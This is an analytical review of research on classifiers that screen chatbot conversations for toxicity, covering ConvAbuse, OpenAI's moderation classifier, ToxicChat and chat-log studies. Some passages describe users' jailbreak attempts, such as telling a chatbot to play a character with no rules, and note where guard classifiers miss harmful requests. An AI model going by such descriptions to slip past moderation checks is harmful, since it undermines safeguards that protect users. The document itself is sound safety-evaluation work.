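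Workers trying to get bad replies out of the bot tended to begin by swearing at it, which existing classifiers caught easily. Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics instead. Based on their regression coefficients, the odds that raters would judge a worker's message unacceptable fell by about 30%, while the odds for a bot's reply rose by about 20%. A classifier that screened only users' messages for offensiveness would have had less to catch, even though the bots' replies got worse.

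A chatbot's reply can also be harmful because of the message it answers, even when its wording is harmless. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, collected about 11,000 pairs of a message and a reply, and removed replies that looked unsafe on their own. For example, "I think so" is unsafe as a reply to a racist claim. Other unsafe replies encourage self-harm or give medical advice that a general chatbot should not give.

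Sun and colleagues mainly measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe items. Random guessing scored 0.51. Given only the reply, Perspective API scored 0.41 and the comment classifier Detoxify 0.40, because both labeled nearly everything safe. With the user's message included, they scored 0.58 and 0.59. Sun and colleagues attribute this improvement to toxic content in some of the users' messages, so the classifiers were partly detecting toxic messages rather than unsafe replies. Facebook's 2019 classifier scored 0.59 and its 2020 successor 0.67, while a system trained on the new message-reply pairs scored 0.86.

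The researchers had filtered out the cases that comment classifiers handle best, so these low scores understate how well the classifiers would do on a random sample of chatbot replies. Sun and colleagues still recommend a comment classifier as a first check, followed by a second classifier that considers the conversation.

### ConvAbuse

Paid workers pretending to be difficult users may not behave like real ones. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) used messages that people had voluntarily sent to three working systems. Alana v2 was a voice chatbot from the 2018 Alexa Prize, with a female-sounding voice. CarbonBot was designed to sell carbon offsets to air travellers on Facebook Messenger. The third was a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist, and its conversations dated from 2002 to 2007.

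The researchers kept all of CarbonBot's messages. From the other two systems, they chose conversations with varying amounts of language from lists of swear words and hate terms, including some with none. Eight gender studies students labelled the 6,837 messages, with at least three judging each one. The students saw the bot's previous turn and the exchange before it, and rated the message from +1 (not abusive) to −3 (strongly abusive). They also recorded the target, the type of abuse and whether it was explicit. Their agreement on whether a message was abusive at all was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.45 for the Wikipedia attack labels.

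Annotators rated messages in ConvAbuse as abusive about 20% of the time, but only 6.7% of the time for CarbonBot, the one system whose messages were not sampled by keyword. The system was the target of 92% of the abuse. In a Twitter dataset that Cercas Curry and colleagues used for comparison, only 47% of the abuse was aimed at the other party in the conversation, and the rest was mostly about other individuals or groups. Sexual harassment made up 40% of the abuse in ConvAbuse, sexism 19% and insults to the system's intelligence 12%. Attacks on sexual orientation, disability or origin, which are common on Twitter, were rare. Messages in ConvAbuse averaged five to seven words, compared with 65 for Wikipedia comments.

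Some comment classifiers did surprisingly well despite these differences. The table shows macro F1 on ConvAbuse for BERT and for a linear classifier that counts words.

| Training data | BERT | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia comments, full set | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Wikipedia comments, cut to a comparable size | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| CarbonBot messages only | 0.43 | 0.72 |
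| Tweets | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Wikipedia comments were a good proxy for finding abuse in chatbot conversations. With the full set of comments, BERT's transfer gap was under 0.01, and the linear classifier did better when trained on the comments than on ConvAbuse. Cercas Curry and colleagues emphasise the size-matched comparison, where BERT's gap was 0.05, and conclude that developers need conversational data. That comparison isolates the effect of the source, but a developer in 2021 could download the full Wikipedia set as easily as part of it.

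Perspective API managed only 0.74, despite having Wikipedia comments in its training data. The choice of threshold may account for some of that.

Training on the tweets gave much worse results than training on an equal quantity of Wikipedia comments. It was even worse than never flagging anything, which would get a macro F1 of about 0.45 on this test set. This result is odd enough to need repeating before anyone relies on it, but it is a reason not to treat "social media data" as a single thing. Conversational data did not guarantee good results either, since CarbonBot supplied so few abusive examples that BERT learned almost nothing from them.

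Adding the preceding turns made almost no difference to BERT's score on ConvAbuse. This seems to contradict the 2019 result, but the workers in that experiment had been looking for insults that needed context, whereas most people who insult a chatbot have no reason to be subtle. The keyword sampling may also have favoured explicit abuse, which would raise comment classifiers' scores, although flagging the listed words scored only 0.55.

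### Abuse with no victim and no request

The good result for Wikipedia comments doesn't carry over to harmful requests, because insulting an assistant is different from asking it for something harmful. A user who types "I think you're an idiot" hurts no reader and asks for nothing, so there is no dangerous answer for a guard model to prevent.

Cercas Curry and colleagues object to such messages because they imitate the harassment of women, and because many commercial assistants have female personas that respond submissively. They don't claim that the messages wrong the machine. Their objections are reasons to detect the abuse and choose a good reply, which is what they wanted a classifier for, but not strong reasons to refuse service. Xu and colleagues cite work in which changing the subject was better at preventing repeat offences than asking users why they had made the remark.

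A guard for harmful requests should therefore allow many of the messages that ConvAbuse labels as abusive. A developer who tested such a guard on the dataset would count these correct decisions as errors. The boundary is less clear for sexual messages. If an assistant can write erotica or make images, "I wanna see you naked" may be a request that the provider's policy forbids.

### How common each kind is in chat logs

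Two later studies counted these categories in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between users and 25 language models on a free website from April to August 2023. Many of the users came to test or compare models, so jailbreaks and sexual role-play are probably more common in the dataset than in ordinary use.

In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) studied who introduces toxicity into conversations. They took 500 English conversations containing at least one message that OpenAI's moderation tool had scored at 0.25 or higher, then read back from the most toxic message to find what had prompted it. It was usually the user: some demanded toxic text outright, and others provoked it, for example by telling the model to play an insulting pirate. Models occasionally produced toxic text after only a hint, and very rarely with no prompting.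 Only users lost their temper, usually over a refusal or a poor answer.

The researchers disagreed with the moderation tool in 8% of the conversations. For example, it had flagged a programmer who asked "how can I remove these children?" about elements of a web page. They also noticed that follow-up requests could score low because a user who wants more of the same only has to type "Tell me more". Since the sample came from conversations the tool had flagged, it can't show how many polite harmful requests the tool missed.

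Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 1.5 million English user messages from the same collection using a list of patterns for insults, threats, jailbreaks and similar pressure on the model, and the OpenAI moderation labels that came with the data. At least one of these detectors flagged 4.96% of messages. After checking samples with a language model, the researchers estimated that 0.90% of messages contained mistreatment aimed at the assistant.

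Even the 0.90% includes jailbreak attempts and pressure for sexual content. Multiplying the flag rates for profanity, insults and threats by their measured precision gives about 0.13% of messages. Hostile messages that only the moderation tool caught add about 0.07%. The total is roughly one message in 500.

Requests for toxic text were more common than hostility toward the assistant. The moderation tool flagged 1.10% of messages for harassment or hate, and most of those matched none of the hostility patterns. In a sample of 223 of these unmatched messages, 8.1% were attacks on the assistant. In typical examples of the rest, users asked the model for a racist story or told it to play a member of some group and say something toxic. This suggests that roughly 0.8% of all messages contained harassing or hateful language that wasn't aimed at the assistant, four times the share that was hostile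 to it. The tool also flagged 2.58% of messages for sexual content.

These rates are rough. The detectors missed some cases, neither covered requests for help with fraud, and more than a third of the flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier one.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the categories appear at different points in a conversation. Flags for jailbreaks and other coercion were most common in the first message, at 1.14%, and fell to 0.53% in the second. Flags for insults, threats and swearing rose during longer conversations, reaching 1.25% by the twelfth message. Hostile messages were nearly twice as common after the assistant apologised as after other replies (3.16% against 1.66%). Many of those apologies came with a refusal or a reply that didn't really answer the user, so a guard that blocked angry messages would probably block a fair number of complaints about the assistant.

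## OpenAI's moderation classifier and its production traffic

Most researchers who tested comment classifiers on chatbots between 2019 and 2021 paid people to write the test messages or used logs from a few small systems. Markov and colleagues had OpenAI's production traffic, because customers were already building products on the company's language models. They used it to develop the classifier behind the Moderation API, a service that scores text for harmful content. Their 2022 paper is the clearest early measurement from inside a company of how much worse a classifier performs when it is trained on public data. But the traffic predates ChatGPT, and most of it was probably unlike a conversation with an assistant.

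### What the classifier looked for

The classifier scores each text in eight categories. Five are broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover more severe forms of the first three: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The taxonomy exempts some text on these subjects, such as sex education or hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them.

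These definitions mostly describe what a text contains, and none covers a polite request for help with fraud, hacking or burglary. OpenAI had already reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that some kinds of misuse were more common than it expected, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The taxonomy covers the role-play but has no category for the spam. In the same post, OpenAI criticized existing safety datasets because they often measured everything as "toxicity" and used prompts unlike those of real users.

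Labeling text by its likely use was also difficult. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI paper, reports that labelers at first judged whether each output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They instead asked about visible properties, such as sexual or violent content.

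### Finding rare examples

In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 96.57% of texts were safe. The table shows how often each category of harmful content appeared in that sample and among texts that the researchers selected by active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. A text can belong to several categories.

| Category | Random sample | Active learning |
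|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Safe | 96.57% | 59.54% |

Markov and colleagues don't explain why the rates for self-harm and threatening hate in the random sample are roughly double those they give for sampled user prompts (0.04% and 0.017%). The random sample may have included model-generated text or come from another period.

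Hate and harassment together made up at most 0.72% of the random sample, close to the 0.9% of random Wikipedia comments that were personal attacks. The definitions differ, but abuse seems to have been about as common in the traffic as on talk pages.

The researchers selected texts for labelling in rounds. In each round, they used the latest classifier to score every text in a large random batch of traffic. They then chose some texts at random, some with a high score in at least one category, and some with a score near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Annotators labelled the chosen texts, and the researchers retrained the classifier before the next round.

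To measure the benefit of active learning, the researchers compared it with random selection, starting both from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. At the rates in the table, a random batch of 2,000 would contain about two examples of self-harm, while a batch chosen by active learning would contain 37. Active learning led to larger improvements in every category.

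In active learning, a harmful text that the classifier confidently scores as safe can reach an annotator only through the random part of the selection. A classifier first trained on comments might well give such a score to a polite request for harmful help, so active learning could take a long time to correct the mistake.

### Public, synthetic and production data

For the main comparison, Markov and colleagues trained classifiers on three datasets. The smallest had about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and Common Crawl web pages. The next added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the largest also added 60,000 labelled texts from production. The table gives each classifier's AUPRC on the same set of production texts, averaged over three training runs.

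| Category | Public only | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
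| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The gap between the first and last columns is 0.25 for sexual content, 0.43 for hate and 0.56 for self-harm. The self-harm gap is the least surprising, because the researchers had trouble finding any public datasets on the subject. The hate gap is more informative, because academics had been collecting hateful posts for years and public data should have done well in that category.

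The test set had about 5,500 texts. A random sample of that size would have included about five texts involving self-harm and one or two involving threatening hate, which is too few for a meaningful AUPRC, so the researchers presumably added harmful examples. The scores therefore don't measure how well these classifiers would do on unfiltered traffic, but the columns are comparable because the researchers tested every classifier on the same texts.

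Markov and colleagues give several likely reasons for the poor results with public data. Production texts were usually much longer than public examples, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. Many were also few-shot prompts, which contain several worked examples of a task before the case the model has to complete. For example, a customer sorting product reviews might send six labelled reviews and then an unlabelled one. One abusive sentence in the third review could be the only reason to flag several hundred words of text, and a classifier trained on tweets hasn't been trained to detect a single sentence in a text that long. The categories in public datasets also didn't match OpenAI's.

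### Domain adversarial training

A company often has plenty of traffic before any of it is labelled. To use unlabelled traffic, the researchers adapted a method that Shen, Qu and colleagues introduced in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) and tested on sentiment and image classification. The method is meant to stop the classifier from relying on features that show only where a text came from.

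The network has three parts. A feature extractor, $f_z$, turns each text into a list of numbers. A classification head, $f_c$, uses those numbers to predict the harm categories, and learns from labelled examples in the usual way. A domain critic, $f_d$, takes the same numbers and produces a single score, which it tries to make different for public and production texts. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_s} f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_t} f_d(f_z(x)) \right|$$

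where $D_s$ is the public data, $D_t$ is the production data and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. $\mathcal{L}_d$ is thus the difference between the critic's average scores on the two sources.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. The critic adjusts its parameters to make the difference as large as possible.
2. The extractor and the classification head adjust theirs to classify the labelled texts correctly, while the extractor also tries to make the difference small.

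In symbols, with $\mathcal{L}_c$ as the ordinary classification error, training solves

$$\min_{\theta_z, \theta_c} \left\{ \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda \max_{\theta_d} \mathcal{L}_d \right\}$$

where each $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one part. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the match between sources counts, and Markov and colleagues set it to 0.01. They also kept the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01, since a critic without limits could make the difference as large as it liked by multiplying its scores. With a suitable limit, the largest difference approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

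If hashtags are common in the public data and rare in production, the critic can separate the two sources by giving texts with hashtags a high score. Training then makes the extractor encode hashtags less clearly, so the classification head can no longer use them as a sign of hate. The 100,000 production texts the researchers used had to be identified as production data but did not need harm labels.

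With public data alone, the method raised AUPRC from 0.063 to 0.281 for self-harm, from 0.417 to 0.491 for hate and from 0.698 to 0.730 for sexual content. These gains closed 39%, 17% and 13% of the gap to the classifier that used production labels. For graphic violence, the method closed the gap completely.

Most of the benefit disappeared once the training data included labelled production texts. Self-harm rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, and hate fell from 0.843 to 0.818. Graphic violence was the main exception, rising from 0.443 to 0.533. Markov and colleagues suspect that the network couldn't find features that worked very well for both sources. Differences in base rate may also have hurt, because if public datasets contain far more hate than production traffic, making the two look alike blurs some of the difference between hateful and harmless text.

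Domain adversarial training is therefore most useful to a company with unlabelled logs. It doesn't help an outside researcher who has only comments.

### False alarms learned from tweets

While looking for inputs that the classifier got wrong before each release, OpenAI staff found that it gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol. They traced this to academic datasets that supplied many of the hateful examples and consisted entirely of short tweets. The same symbol begins a comment in Python and a heading in Markdown, a common way of formatting text, so a classifier with this error could wrongly flag a lot of harmless text if it were used to guard a modern assistant. A test on tweets would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

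Other false alarms had similar causes. The classifier tended to label "all immigrants." as hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. It also had trouble distinguishing hatred of black people from hatred of black cats. To address this, the researchers built synthetic sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling in the subject with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket.

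They also measured how much of a text the classifier needed to give it a high score. They deleted words from training examples as long as the predicted score stayed above 0.8, and the average example shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, judging by other companies' classifiers and keyword lists. The classifier was therefore mostly responding to unsafe wording, but it needed only a few words of it, and a polite request for a forged invoice contains no such wording.

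### Perspective wins on Jigsaw's comments

Markov and colleagues also compared their finished classifier with Perspective API on several public test sets. The table gives AUPRC for most of the labels.

| Test set | Label | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set | Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| | Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| | Harassment | 0.39 | 0.62 |
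| Jigsaw comments | Toxic | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| | Obscene | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| | Insult | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| | Threat | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| | Identity hate | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Tweets | Offensive | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| | Hate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Stormfront posts | Hate | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Jigsaw's Perspective scored higher than OpenAI's classifier on four of the five Jigsaw labels, including "toxic", even though OpenAI's training data included half of the Jigsaw training comments. OpenAI's classifier did better on OpenAI's own test set, so which classifier someone would pick depends on the test they use.

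Much of the reversal comes from mapping one company's categories onto the other's. OpenAI's classifier has no toxicity category, so the researchers used its harassment score. For "obscene" they used its sexual content score, which doesn't measure ordinary swearing well. Both companies have a hate category, and for that category OpenAI's classifier did better on all four test sets, including Jigsaw's. Comment datasets can apparently give a consistent ranking of two classifiers when the labels mean the same thing.

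All four sets consist of public or model-generated text, though. Markov and colleagues report no result for Perspective on production traffic, so the comparison can't show whether any of these rankings would hold there.

### What the gap measures

The 0.43 gap for hate is large, but it doesn't cleanly measure how useful social media comments are for building a guard for an assistant.

The public data included Common Crawl pages as well as comments, and OpenAI's annotators had labelled those pages according to OpenAI's own taxonomy, so a builder with only academic labels might have done worse. In the ConvAbuse results, Wikipedia comments worked well and tweets very badly, which suggests that the choice of academic datasets also matters. Markov and colleagues don't break their results down by dataset.

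Adding production texts also made the training set 38% larger, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The 69,000 synthetic examples, which serve as a rough control for quantity, raised the score for hate by 0.13, and the 60,000 production texts then raised it by another 0.29. For self-harm, the increases were 0.02 and 0.54. The synthetic examples helped more only for sexual content involving minors. In a separate experiment, adding twice as many noisy synthetic examples as there were labelled ones made the classifier worse.

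The control is imperfect because at least some of the synthetic examples targeted particular faults, such as the one with black cats. If active learning supplied the production texts, they also contained an unusually high share of harmful examples. Adding another 60,000 public examples instead would have been a better test.

The production traffic itself is a larger problem for applying the result to assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that 45.6% of the prompts people typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, were requests to generate text and only 8.4% were chat. These prompts didn't come from customers' products, so the mix in production may have been different. But *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also describes a service for checking text from products built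 on OpenAI's API, such as one company's virtual characters.

Users wrote few-shot prompts to get good results from models that followed instructions poorly. Users of current assistants need them much less, so one reason for the gap is now less important. Many messages to assistants are also short, which makes them more like comments than long few-shot prompts are. For hate, the gap between comments and messages to an assistant could well be smaller than 0.43.

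The study provides no evidence about requests for harmful help, because its taxonomy left them out. Public datasets and production labels both covered hateful text, yet the classifier's score fell by half when it was trained on public data. Differences in length, format and labelling rules can therefore cause a large drop in performance even when toxicity and harmfulness roughly coincide. A classifier guarding an assistant would have to handle those differences as well as harmful requests that contain nothing toxic.

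OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) introduces gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text by reasoning from a written policy. It reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform these models.

### The "prompts" in OpenAI's test set

OpenAI couldn't release its production texts for privacy and legal reasons, so the 1,680 items in its public test set are text from Common Crawl and text generated by a model.

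Researchers who build guards have nonetheless used the set to test how well guards judge users' prompts. Inan and colleagues call the items "prompt examples", and *WildGuard* (2024), which introduces another guard, lists them as prompts with "prompt harm labels". *GLiGuard* still used the set to test prompt classification in May 2026.

*ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes a family of guards from Google, also calls the items prompt examples, but notes that the Common Crawl text resembles neither a user's prompt nor a model's output in style. The researchers gave the items to their guards as model replies, with an empty user prompt. Others entered them as user prompts, so published scores on this set don't always come from the same task.

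The set also has a much higher share of unsafe items than real traffic. *Granite Guardian* (2024) counts 522 unsafe items, or 31%, about nine times the share in OpenAI's random production sample. A good score shows that a guard recognises hateful, sexual or violent passages in web text, which is useful for checking replies and pasted documents, but it's weak evidence of how well the guard recognises harmful requests. In *ShieldGemma*'s comparison, OpenAI's own classifier has an AUPRC of 0.86 on this set and 0.59 on ToxicChat's real messages, although the two sets also differ in base rate and in what counts as harmful.

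### Illicit advice

OpenAI added categories for help with wrongdoing on September 26, 2024, more than two years after it launched its moderation service. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduces "illicit", which covers instructions or advice on committing wrongdoing, and "illicit/violent", which covers wrongdoing that involves violence. Its example of illicit text is "how to shoplift", which contains no insult, threat or swear word. The post also lists a category for instructions on self-harm but doesn't call it new, so OpenAI must have added it between the 2022 paper and this post.

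OpenAI's current documentation defines "illicit" as content that gives advice, but its example, "how to shoplift", is something a user would ask, so the category seems to cover both questions and answers. Developers can now get separate scores for a model's input and its output, and the documentation warns that a refusal may itself be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

WildChat came out in May 2024, before the Moderation API had a category for illicit advice. This is partly why sexual content dominated the paper's count of flagged messages.

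OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same 2024 model, which was trained partly on real-world data with identifying details removed. It lists an AUPRC of 0.747 for "illicit" and 0.725 for "illicit/violent". As in 2022, the company reports results only on public data. It names the 2022 test set and several collections of comments and posts. None of these had labels for illicit advice when Markov and colleagues used them, and OpenAI doesn't explain which texts it used to calculate the two scores.

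## ToxicChat

OpenAI couldn't release its production texts, so nobody outside the company could repeat its comparison. Messages to the public demo of Vicuna could be released, because a notice on the demo reserved the right to distribute what visitors typed. Vicuna is an open chatbot that its developers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on conversations users had shared online. A team at the University of California, San Diego, labelled a sample of the demo's messages and published it in 2023 as *ToxicChat*. The team then trained versions of the same small model separately on comments, tweets, machine-written text and real prompts, and tested each version on real prompts.

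### How the researchers built the dataset

The researchers took a random sample of conversations from March 30 to April 12, 2023, and kept only the user's first message in each. They dropped messages of fewer than three words and nearly all non-English messages, and masked email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. Because some of these details might have remained, four of the researchers labelled the prompts themselves instead of showing them to crowd workers.

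All four annotators first labelled the same 720 prompts. They agreed 96.11% of the time and judged 7.22% of the prompts toxic. High agreement is expected when so few prompts are flagged, since two people who each flagged 7% at random would agree about 87% of the time. If the published figure is an average over pairs of annotators, Cohen's kappa is about 0.7, which is still respectable for this kind of judgement.

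During this trial, the researchers noticed messages in which users tried to trick the chatbot into ignoring its policies, often by telling it to play a character with no rules. Many of these messages contained nothing offensive, but the researchers counted them as toxic and gave them an extra label, "jailbreaking".

Reading thousands of mostly harmless prompts takes a long time, so the researchers used Perspective API to skip the easy ones. They treated any prompt that Perspective scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading it. They had chosen this threshold on the trial prompts, where it set aside 61% of the total and missed one of 48 toxic ones. (A rate of 7.22% would mean 52 toxic prompts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

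In the first stage, the researchers collected 7,599 prompts. They used Perspective to screen out 4,668 as non-toxic and labelled the other 2,931. In the second stage, they labelled another 2,756 by hand. Two people read each prompt and settled disagreements by discussion, and the researchers used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts they had missed.

The finished dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks. According to a blog post that accompanied *ToxicChat*, people labeled 5,634 of the prompts, and the other 4,532 count as "non-toxic" only because Perspective gave them a low score.

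### Four existing tools

The researchers randomly split the dataset into training and test halves, then ran four existing tools on the test half. Two were commercial services, OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective, which they used with the suggested thresholds. The other two were ToxDectRoberta, a classifier trained on tweets, and HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities.

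| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.053 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 0.206 | 10.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 0.346 | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 0.116 | 60.5% |

Perspective flagged very few prompts, though its flags were nearly always correct. The test half contained roughly 360 toxic prompts, and Perspective's scores imply that it flagged about 11 prompts, 10 of them correctly. If a company had used it as a guard, more than 97% of the toxic prompts would have reached the model. The company would have received hardly any complaints about false alarms, and might have taken that as a sign that the guard was working.

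OpenAI's tool did better but still missed 88% of the toxic prompts. OpenAI had trained it partly on production traffic, so social media data alone can't explain the failure. The tool's categories at the time didn't cover some of what the annotators called toxic, and its threshold may have been too high for this test.

There is good evidence that the thresholds mattered. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, found that OpenAI's yes-or-no verdict missed too many toxic prompts, so they used the highest of its category scores instead. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts, the tool caught 39% of the toxic ones, and at one that wrongly flagged 10%, it caught 86%. OpenAI may have updated the tool between the two studies, but its scores clearly allow a higher recall than 11.7%.

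The same is true of Perspective. If the researchers had flagged every trial prompt that scored above 0.037, they would have flagged about 283 of the 720, including 47 of the 48 toxic ones. Recall would have been 98% and precision about 17%, for an F1 of 0.28 instead of 0.053. This F1 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on those same prompts. But Perspective scored most toxic prompts higher than most harmless ones, which made it useful for choosing which prompts people should read. No provider could use that threshold to block messages, since it would refuse about two in five.

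### HateBERT's strange scores

HateBERT reached a recall of 77.3% by flagging about 87% of all prompts. At a base rate of 7.1%, 71 of every 1,000 prompts are toxic, and HateBERT would catch 55 of them. Its precision was only 6.3%, so it must have flagged about 870 prompts to catch those 55.

HateBERT did worse than chance. Flagging 870 of the 1,000 prompts at random would catch about 62 toxic ones, more than HateBERT did. It flagged around 88% of harmless prompts but only 77% of toxic ones, so a flag was weak evidence that a prompt was safe.

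The scores also conflict with the description of the experiment. The researchers write that they calculated precision and recall on the human-annotated part of the test half, which leaves out the prompts that Perspective had cleared. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) reports that this part has 2,853 prompts in a January 2024 version of the dataset, 362 of them harmful. HateBERT would have caught 280 of the 362, and to have a precision of 6.3%, it would have had to flag about 4,440 prompts, far more than the 2,853 in that part.

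Both figures are possible on the whole test half of 5,083 prompts, so the researchers probably used that, at least for HateBERT. The choice makes no difference to Perspective, because a prompt that scored below 0.037 could not reach its threshold of 0.7. It makes a large difference to a tool that flags nearly everything. If HateBERT flagged harmless prompts at the same rate in the human-annotated part, its F1 there would be about 0.20 instead of 0.116. Its precision would be 11%, still below the 12.7% that random flagging would achieve.

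A classifier that does worse than chance often has a fault in its setup, such as reversed labels or an unsuitable threshold. The paper doesn't discuss the result, which probably shouldn't count as evidence about whether Reddit posts make good training data.

### One model, eight kinds of training data

Comparing finished tools can't isolate the effect of the training data, because the tools also differ in size, design and threshold. In their other main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small general-purpose language model, on one data source at a time. They trained each version five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

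The ToxicChat paper also cut the larger datasets to similar sizes, for example by using only 8,000 of the 31,935 tweets. The training half of ToxicChat, with about 5,000 prompts, had no advantage in size.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Tweets labelled for hate speech | 22.6% | 15.9% | 0.186 | 7.9% |
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 0.284 | 4.7% |
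| ToxiGen (text generated by GPT-3) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 0.305 | 80.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (web text) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 0.477 | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse (messages to chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 0.516 | 32.3% |
| All six combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 0.427 | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 0.721 | 83.5% |

The transfer gap for the Jigsaw comments is 0.44. A classifier trained on them caught 19% of toxic prompts, while the same model trained on a similar amount of real prompts caught 69%. This is the most direct result so far for someone who wants to build a guard for an assistant but has only comments. The comparison is also cleaner than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's training sets differed in size and each contained the previous one.

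The classifier trained on Jigsaw data flagged few prompts, and only slightly more than half of those were toxic. The one trained on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of snippets from web pages, caught almost as many toxic prompts as the one trained on ToxicChat but raised about five times as many false alarms. Web text apparently taught the model what toxic prompts look like, but not how to tell them from harmless prompts on similar subjects.

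ConvAbuse had the highest score of the outside sources. Its lead over RealToxicityPrompts is uncertain, because its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.08 across runs, but its lead over the Jigsaw comments is much larger, at 0.23. This is surprising, because classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments had done almost as well on ConvAbuse's own test set as those trained on ConvAbuse. Comments were evidently a good substitute for messages that insult a chatbot, but not for the wider range of toxic prompts that people sent to Vicuna. ConvAbuse may have helped because so much of it is sexual, but this is a guess, since the researchers don't report which kinds of toxic prompt each classifier caught.

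The movie reviews, which come from Rotten Tomatoes, can be ignored because nobody would expect training on them to make a classifier much better at detecting toxicity.

### Why pooling the sources didn't help

Training on all six datasets combined gave an F1 of 0.427, better than four of the datasets individually but clearly worse than RealToxicityPrompts or ConvAbuse alone. The researchers do not explain why.

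One likely reason is that the datasets' labels contradict each other. A tweet that swears at the weather counts as harmless in a hate speech dataset, but a comment with the same words may well be labelled toxic in the Jigsaw data. A model trained on both must either compromise between the two rules or learn to recognise which dataset a text came from and apply that dataset's rule. Neither approach helps it classify prompts, which don't resemble the text in any of the datasets. Markov and colleagues had already warned that mixing in academic datasets could make a classifier worse.

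The scores fit this explanation fairly well. The combined classifier's recall was 37.2%, between the low figures for tweets and comments and the high ones for ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. It flagged only 5.1% of jailbreaks, about the same as the classifier trained on Jigsaw comments alone, while the one trained on ToxiGen flagged 80%. The sources whose harmless examples were unlike anything in ToxicChat seem to have made the combined classifier less likely to flag messages.

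Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that failures of this kind can also occur because different harms require different decision boundaries, which interfere when one model has to learn them all. They built a system that sends each conversation to one or more specialist guards, but their evidence for interference is modest. After they relabelled nine datasets under a single set of categories, the best specialist system scored 0.710 at identifying the type of harm (F1 averaged over categories), compared with 0.705 for the best single model. This suggests that a single model can learn many kinds of harm if the labels are consistent, and that contradictory labels are the main problem with pooling datasets.

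The other likely reason is that none of the six sources contained many requests to a capable assistant. Even ConvAbuse came from chatbots that could do little for their users. Adding more text without such requests can't teach a model to recognize them. Leaving out one source at a time, starting with the movie reviews, would have been a simple way to tell these explanations apart.

### How much of the gap is due to jailbreaks

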